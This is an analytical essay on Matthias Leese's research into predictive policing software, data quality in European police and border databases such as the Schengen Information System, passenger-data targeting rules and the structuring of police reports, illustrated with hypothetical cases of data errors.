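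Police officers had three concerns about commercial software. The first was control over data, because they doubted that citizens would want a private company to work with police records. The second was that they could not see how the programs reached their results. One analyst recalled a company that had refused to let a potential customer have its code independently evaluated. The third was accountability. A senior officer said that when somebody asks how the police came to a decision, the police cannot answer that the machine told them what to do. Leese relates these concerns to "digital sovereignty", the ability of a state to control the technology it depends on. He argues that scholars have been too quick to assume that only civil society worries about what such software does to democracy.

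The interviews are good evidence of how police officers talk about software, but weaker evidence of why they dropped it, because the reasons they gave make them look good. *Criminal Futures* gives more mundane reasons for the cantonal police of Zurich. They found PRECOBS difficult to connect to their other systems, and it needed a large number of burglaries to be useful and covered no other crime. The preference for in-house software also had limits. By 2020, North Rhine-Westphalia, which had built SKALA itself, was planning to work with Palantir. Leese acknowledges that state ownership alone does not make software more democratic. Even if the police can inspect a program, the people they stop may not be able to.

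### Seven recommendations and their critics

In December 2020 Leese presented the book's seven recommendations to police chiefs and policymakers in a short policy paper, *Predictive Policing*. The paper advises police not to mistake data for a true picture of the world, and to use only tools they can understand, whether they buy or build them. Police should rule out full automation, and humans should make all decisions, with a formal right to override the software. Officers on the street should treat a forecast as a possibility, not as evidence, and should know that it can make them more suspicious of the people they meet. Finally, predictive policing should not replace long-term programmes that deal with the causes of crime.

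The paper, subtitled "Proceed, but with Care", opens by stating that data-driven analytics can make police work more effective and efficient, although the book had just explained why it was almost impossible to prove that predictive policing prevented crime. *Rethinking predictive policing*, a chapter by another scholar, is more sceptical. It contrasts community policing, which has proven effective at preventing crime, with predictive technologies used repressively, which have yet to show their merit. Leese's recommendations are sensible for a department that has already decided to use such software, but they offer little help to one still deciding whether to buy it.

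Reviewers liked the book. In *Rezension*, a review for a German criminology blog, Altenhain (2021) calls it arguably the first book-length study of predictive policing in practice and considers the chapters on daily police work the most original. Poechhacker (2022), whom Egbert and Leese thank in their preface for his feedback, calls it by far the most comprehensive and best-informed study of the subject he has come across, in a German review also titled *Criminal Futures*. He would have liked a fuller explanation of the theory for readers unfamiliar with STS, and he finds the choice of ethical topics hardly surprising. The second criticism is fair for the general discussion of bias and transparency, but less so for the interviews in which patrol officers discuss whom they stop.

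Altenhain also thinks the police's desire for ever larger databases deserves more critical attention, and calls for public scrutiny and legal safeguards. Egbert and Leese describe this trend in detail, but none of their seven recommendations would limit how much data the police may collect or combine. That is a serious gap now that police forces use platforms such as hessenDATA.

The recommendations on human control depend most on evidence that does not yet exist. The AI Act similarly requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override it and be aware of automation bias. The operators in the study were already allowed to override PRECOBS, but some hesitated to do so. A second reviewer or a checklist may make it easier for them to disagree with the software, but neither guarantees that they will be right. Departments would also have to record why an operator rejected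 an alert and whether a burglary followed.

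## Professorship and research on European police and border data, since 2021

In 2021, Leese won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council for CURATE, a study of data quality in European police and border cooperation, according to the University of Zurich. The Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation has funded CURATE. The project followed *Criminal Futures*, in which analysts often had to repair records before they could forecast burglaries.

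ETH Zurich appointed Leese Assistant Professor for Technology and Governance some time after December 2020, when he was still a senior researcher. The appointment probably came before June 2023, because ETH's archive lists a project report from that month, *Data quality in European law enforcement and border control cooperation* by Leese and Marugg (2023), under a unit with his name. He still holds the post in late 2026. Since 2025 he has also been editor-in-chief of the *Journal of International Relations and Development*, and the University of Zurich lists a weekly course by him for autumn 2026. One of his recent papers, *A quantum of responsibility?* (2025), compares national frameworks for governing quantum technology and the views of experts.

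CURATE studies what happens when authorities act on shared records that may be wrong, late or incompatible. Data quality is how accurate, complete, current and usable records are for a given purpose. In *Data quality in police work* (2024), Leese argues that it means different things for different police tasks. A burglary record with the wrong house number may still be usable for a map of the district, but a detective who relies on it will go to the wrong address. Leese calls the work of keeping records trustworthy "data curation", a term he chose to stress that a record needs care for as long as anyone uses it and that many people and programs share the job.

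### A stolen passport in the Schengen Information System

His main example is the Schengen Information System (SIS), a shared database in which European countries post alerts asking each other to look out for people and for objects such as vehicles, weapons and identity documents. The system started in 1995 to make up for the end of border checks between member countries. It now holds more than 90 million records from 29 countries, according to CIPS (2025), a research centre at the University of Ottawa where Leese presented the project. Statewatch's *Schengen Information System* describes the original design, in which a central computer in Strasbourg sent each country's alerts to copies of the database in all the others.

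Suppose Ana Duarte reports her passport stolen in Lisbon on a Friday evening. The officer copies the number from a photo on her phone and types an 8 instead of a 6. Soon every country in the system has an alert for the passport of Rui Matos, a dentist from Porto. Duarte notices the mistake on Saturday and calls the police, but the officer who took her report is off duty until Wednesday.

On Monday Matos changes planes in Zurich on his way to São Paulo, and the border guard's screen shows his passport as stolen, but under a different name. Someone in Lisbon may have mistyped the number of the stolen passport, or Matos's passport may be forged, and the guard cannot tell which. She holds Matos while the Swiss office that handles such cases contacts its Portuguese counterpart, and he misses his flight. Meanwhile the thief can travel on Duarte's passport, because its real number is not in the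 system.

A border guard has to trust data from a colleague she has never met. A case officer at a national centre for police cooperation told Leese that trustworthiness is the most important quality of data. Leese argues that this trust comes from the work of technical and operational staff in national and EU offices who check and correct records. He is writing a book about this work, which few people outside these offices notice, although every border check depends on it.

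How well police and border authorities maintain data quality varies from country to country. In early 2023, Leese and Marugg surveyed 65 national police and border organisations. They found growing awareness of data quality and more professional routines, but also very different approaches. These differences worry them because EU systems combine records from different countries, and they call for further reform and harmonisation. The survey is good evidence about procedures, but finding out how many records are wrong would require comparing a sample of alerts with the original files.

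Even a correct entry can be misunderstood if countries classify the same things differently. One police force may distinguish a stolen passport from a lost one, while another puts both in a single category. Databases address this with code tables, which list the permitted values for a field and give each a code. Leese studies these tables in *Ordering EU internal security* (2026), where he connects them with "epistemic stabilisation", roughly the effort to keep a piece of knowledge the same as it passes between organisations. A shared table would give "stolen" the same meaning for police in Lisbon and Zurich, though it would not catch a wrong digit.

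### How the database grew

The Schengen Information System (SIS) began as a simple way to share information and became a database for investigations. Leese and Vanessa Ugolini ask in *Politics of creep* (2024) why this change caused so little public debate. They use "creep" to mean the gradual, unforeseen or stealthy development of a system beyond its original purpose.

They describe two ways it happened. Planners built dormant features into the system, to be switched on once the technology was mature or the law allowed it. Officials also kept checking whether the technologies they wanted were ready, and intervened in publicly funded research programmes to help develop them.

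eu-LISA says the SIS has had automated fingerprint identification since 2018. Officers can now identify a person from fingerprints alone, according to Biometric Update's *eu-LISA launches first phase of the SIS II AFIS platform*. Before, a wanted person with a convincing false name had a fair chance of avoiding detection.

It is debatable whether this counts as stealth. Legislators have a say if a feature stays off until there is a law for it, but by the time they vote, engineers have already designed it and taxpayers have partly paid for it, which makes it harder to refuse. The growth also met some opposition. Statewatch was already calling technical innovation a pretext for more data and control while the second version of the system was still under construction. Leese and Ugolini claim that such warnings achieved little, and they seem to be right on this point.

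The number of alerts on people in the system also roughly doubled between 2022 and the end of 2025, to almost two million. Authorities ran nearly 17.8 billion searches in 2025, 18 per cent more than the year before. With so many searches, even a very small share of false matches would affect many travellers like Matos.

### Speed against accuracy

Duarte's correction came too late because of a duty roster. In *Not so fast! Data temporalities in law enforcement and border control*, Leese and Pollozek (2023) found that such delays are common in organisations that buy software to react faster. They combined Leese's material on PRECOBS with research on how the EU border agency Frontex used its reporting system, JORA, in its operation in Greece.

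Burglary victims mostly call the police between four in the afternoon and two in the morning, when few officers are at the station to check reports. Many departments leave corrections to the officer who made the entry, who may not be back for days. Since PRECOBS alerts go out of date within days, several departments fed the software from the rough files they used to manage their workload instead of the slower, more reliable case files. They would rather send some patrols to the wrong neighbourhood than wait until the forecast was useless.

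At Frontex, a report on a single boat has more than 60 fields. Some concern the migrants' identities, which officials establish only after the rescue, landing and registration. The person who compiles the report has to chase the coast guard, the police and Frontex units by phone and messenger app, which can take up to a day. Border guards often write their part only after a mission because rescue and first aid take priority.

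Frontex has more reason than a burglary unit to wait for good data. It uses the same reports to plan patrols, analyse migration trends and ask the European Commission and member states for more resources. A mistaken burglary alert wastes one patrol's time, whereas a mistake in these reports can influence budgets and policy for much longer. Leese and Pollozek did not design the two studies as a formal comparison, and the organisations differ in many other ways. Still, they argue convincingly that there is no single right speed for data, which complicates any attempt to set one quality standard for all of Europe's police records.

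### Passenger Information Units

Unlike police, who create their own records, the Passenger Information Units that Leese had written about in 2014 depend on what passengers, travel agents and airlines type into a booking. For *Epistemic fusion*, Glouftsios and Leese (2022) interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021. Nine were staff from three of these units, and the others came from Europol, the Commission and a software company.

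Staff at the units sometimes could not tell whether a passenger existed. When a traveller books a second seat for comfort, the surname on that booking may be "extra seat", and one unit's system had merged these entries into a single passenger who appeared to be on seventy flights at once. Ticket agents in a hurry enter 11111111 as a passport number. Travel agencies put their own email address on every booking so that the airline can't poach the customer. The airlines have little reason to fix these errors because they only need to know whether somebody has paid for the seat.

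The units write rules to flag impossible entries, such as two people on one flight with the same passport number. They also compare bookings with the data that airlines collect at check-in, but passengers who check in online enter that data themselves too. If a record still makes no sense and time is short, the unit discards it.

The units use targeting rules to find suspects whom nobody is looking for yet. These rules give points for features of a booking. Suppose a rule gives three points each for paying in cash, carrying heavy luggage and changing planes, and flags anyone with at least eight. A passenger who does all three gets nine points, and officers stop him. If he flies with a small airline that sends only names and itineraries, he gets three points for the change of planes and is not flagged. Poor data therefore affect travellers unequally, exposing some to false suspicion and letting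 others escape scrutiny because of the airline they chose.

In the units that Glouftsios and Leese studied, the rules come from officers' experience and from data mining. Analysts trace the past journeys of known offenders and turn what they find into rules. They also use algorithms to search old bookings for patterns, then discard coincidences using their knowledge of air travel. As a hypothetical example, one interviewee said that women aged 17 to 25 from a certain country who travel alone and book the day before might be carrying drugs.

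Anybody can understand that profile and a lawyer could challenge it, unlike the shifting, nameless groups described in "The new profiling". Some units were exploring machine learning, but the people Glouftsios and Leese spoke to doubted it would work with such incomplete records. They also thought pattern searches were useful only for crimes that follow a routine. Drug couriers tend to repeat the same route with similar luggage, while sex offenders, one analyst said, have hardly any standard behaviour.

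The European court's 2022 ban on self-adjusting criteria came after these interviews, but it would probably have changed little in the three units, where people already reviewed the patterns before using them. Two of the three considered themselves among the most advanced in the EU, so units elsewhere in the EU may well have relied even less on algorithms. But few agencies were willing to talk to researchers, and those that refused may work differently.

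### Police reports and language models

In March 2023, Leese spent a week at a Swiss cantonal police force, which gave him a desk and a keycard. The analysts wanted to talk about documents rather than analytics, the topic he had expected to discuss. In *Adding Government to Proof* (2025), Leese explains why, using 19 interviews from that force and the authorities it works with.

An officer writes a report about one case for readers such as a prosecutor, a judge or an insurer. It has to "hold in court", as one patrol officer put it, so the officer needs room to describe what happened and justify his actions. An analyst wants to compare thousands of cases and needs the same facts in the same fields. Leese borrows the French statistician Alain Desrosières's distinction between data that serve as proof and data that serve to govern. Police reports work well as proof, but analysts have to make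 them usable for governing afterwards.

As a remedy, the analysis division designed a new form that replaced free text with checkboxes, including ones for hate crime and cybercrime, but the plan mostly ended in new guidelines and training. Managers feared that officers would tick boxes without thinking. One data manager, a former officer, recalled that what had mattered to him was that the handcuffs clicked. Even some of the analysts opposed the checkboxes. One said that such a form only records which officer ticked which box at what time.

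The analysts had good reason for their doubts. When they studied sexualised violence, they would have missed about a quarter of their cases if they had counted only the ticked boxes. In those reports, the officer had left the relevant box empty but described the offence in the text.

So the analysts leave the reports unchanged and extract what they need for each question. They were experimenting with software to do this, and some hoped that large language models would turn free text into structured data. Leese describes this work as tinkering and thinks it is too early to judge its long-term effects. He also argues that the extracted data can tolerate some errors, because they will hardly ever leave the analysts' office and never have to serve as proof.

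That last argument is too reassuring. The results of the analysis are used outside the office, as Leese himself says, and influence where the police send officers and what they try to prevent. The forecasts described in *Criminal Futures* never had to hold up in court either, yet they affected whom patrol officers stopped.

Language models have improved since these interviews, so extraction is probably much easier now, but a model can only extract what somebody wrote down. One analyst was looking for cases in which people had threatened to jump from a height. If the person has gone by the time the patrol arrives, the report may give only a street address and note that nobody was there. The analyst recognised such cases because he knew which addresses were near dangerous bridges. Software could use a list of those places, but someone with local knowledge would have to write it.

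Leese's working paper *Towards systematic data governance in law enforcement* (2026), which draws on the CURATE survey and a case study, recommends that police forces set up a Data Stewardship Unit responsible for data quality, because it is often unclear whose job that is. The unit could standardise data practices and check that they comply with the law. It would need money, political support and some reform of fragmented IT systems. Leese found that some officers in Switzerland ignore the analysts' checkboxes, and officers may ignore the new unit's as well. The unit would probably achieve more if it corrected records itself instead of only issuing rules.

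### Better data and the people in the records

The CURATE working paper *Between control and empowerment* (2024) argues that more accurate records can both protect migrants and be used to control them. It uses the idea of "legibility", meaning how well a state can understand its population from its records.

Suppose Italy has barred a man called Samir Haddad from the Schengen area, and a different Samir Haddad arrives at Vienna airport with a valid visa. If the alert contains only a name and a rough age, the guards may well turn him away. If it also contains fingerprints, they can clear him in a minute. But if the barred man arrives under another name, the guards will use those fingerprints to identify and stop him, even if he is fleeing something that the Italian authorities never considered.

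Even people who distrust border agencies have reason to want better data, because authorities act on bad records too. The police departments in Leese's studies sent out patrols based on files they knew nobody had checked, and a border guard with a doubtful alert will usually hold the traveller before looking into it. Any error then harms the person in the record, who may have no idea what it contains.

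More accurate data helps agencies more reliably than it helps travellers, though. An agency can use a more accurate record at once, without anyone's help, while a traveller benefits only if the error was to his disadvantage. To get it corrected, he may have to find out which country made the entry and persuade an office there to change it, perhaps in a language he doesn't speak. Better data will therefore tend to strengthen control unless migrants also get a practical way to see and challenge their records.

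Even accurate data raises the question of whether the authorities should hold it at all. CORDIS's *Why more data is not the panacea for border security*, about a separate EU-funded project, examines how the growing use of data and AI at borders may harm democracy and rights. An error-free fingerprint database would make these concerns more pressing, because far fewer people could avoid being identified.
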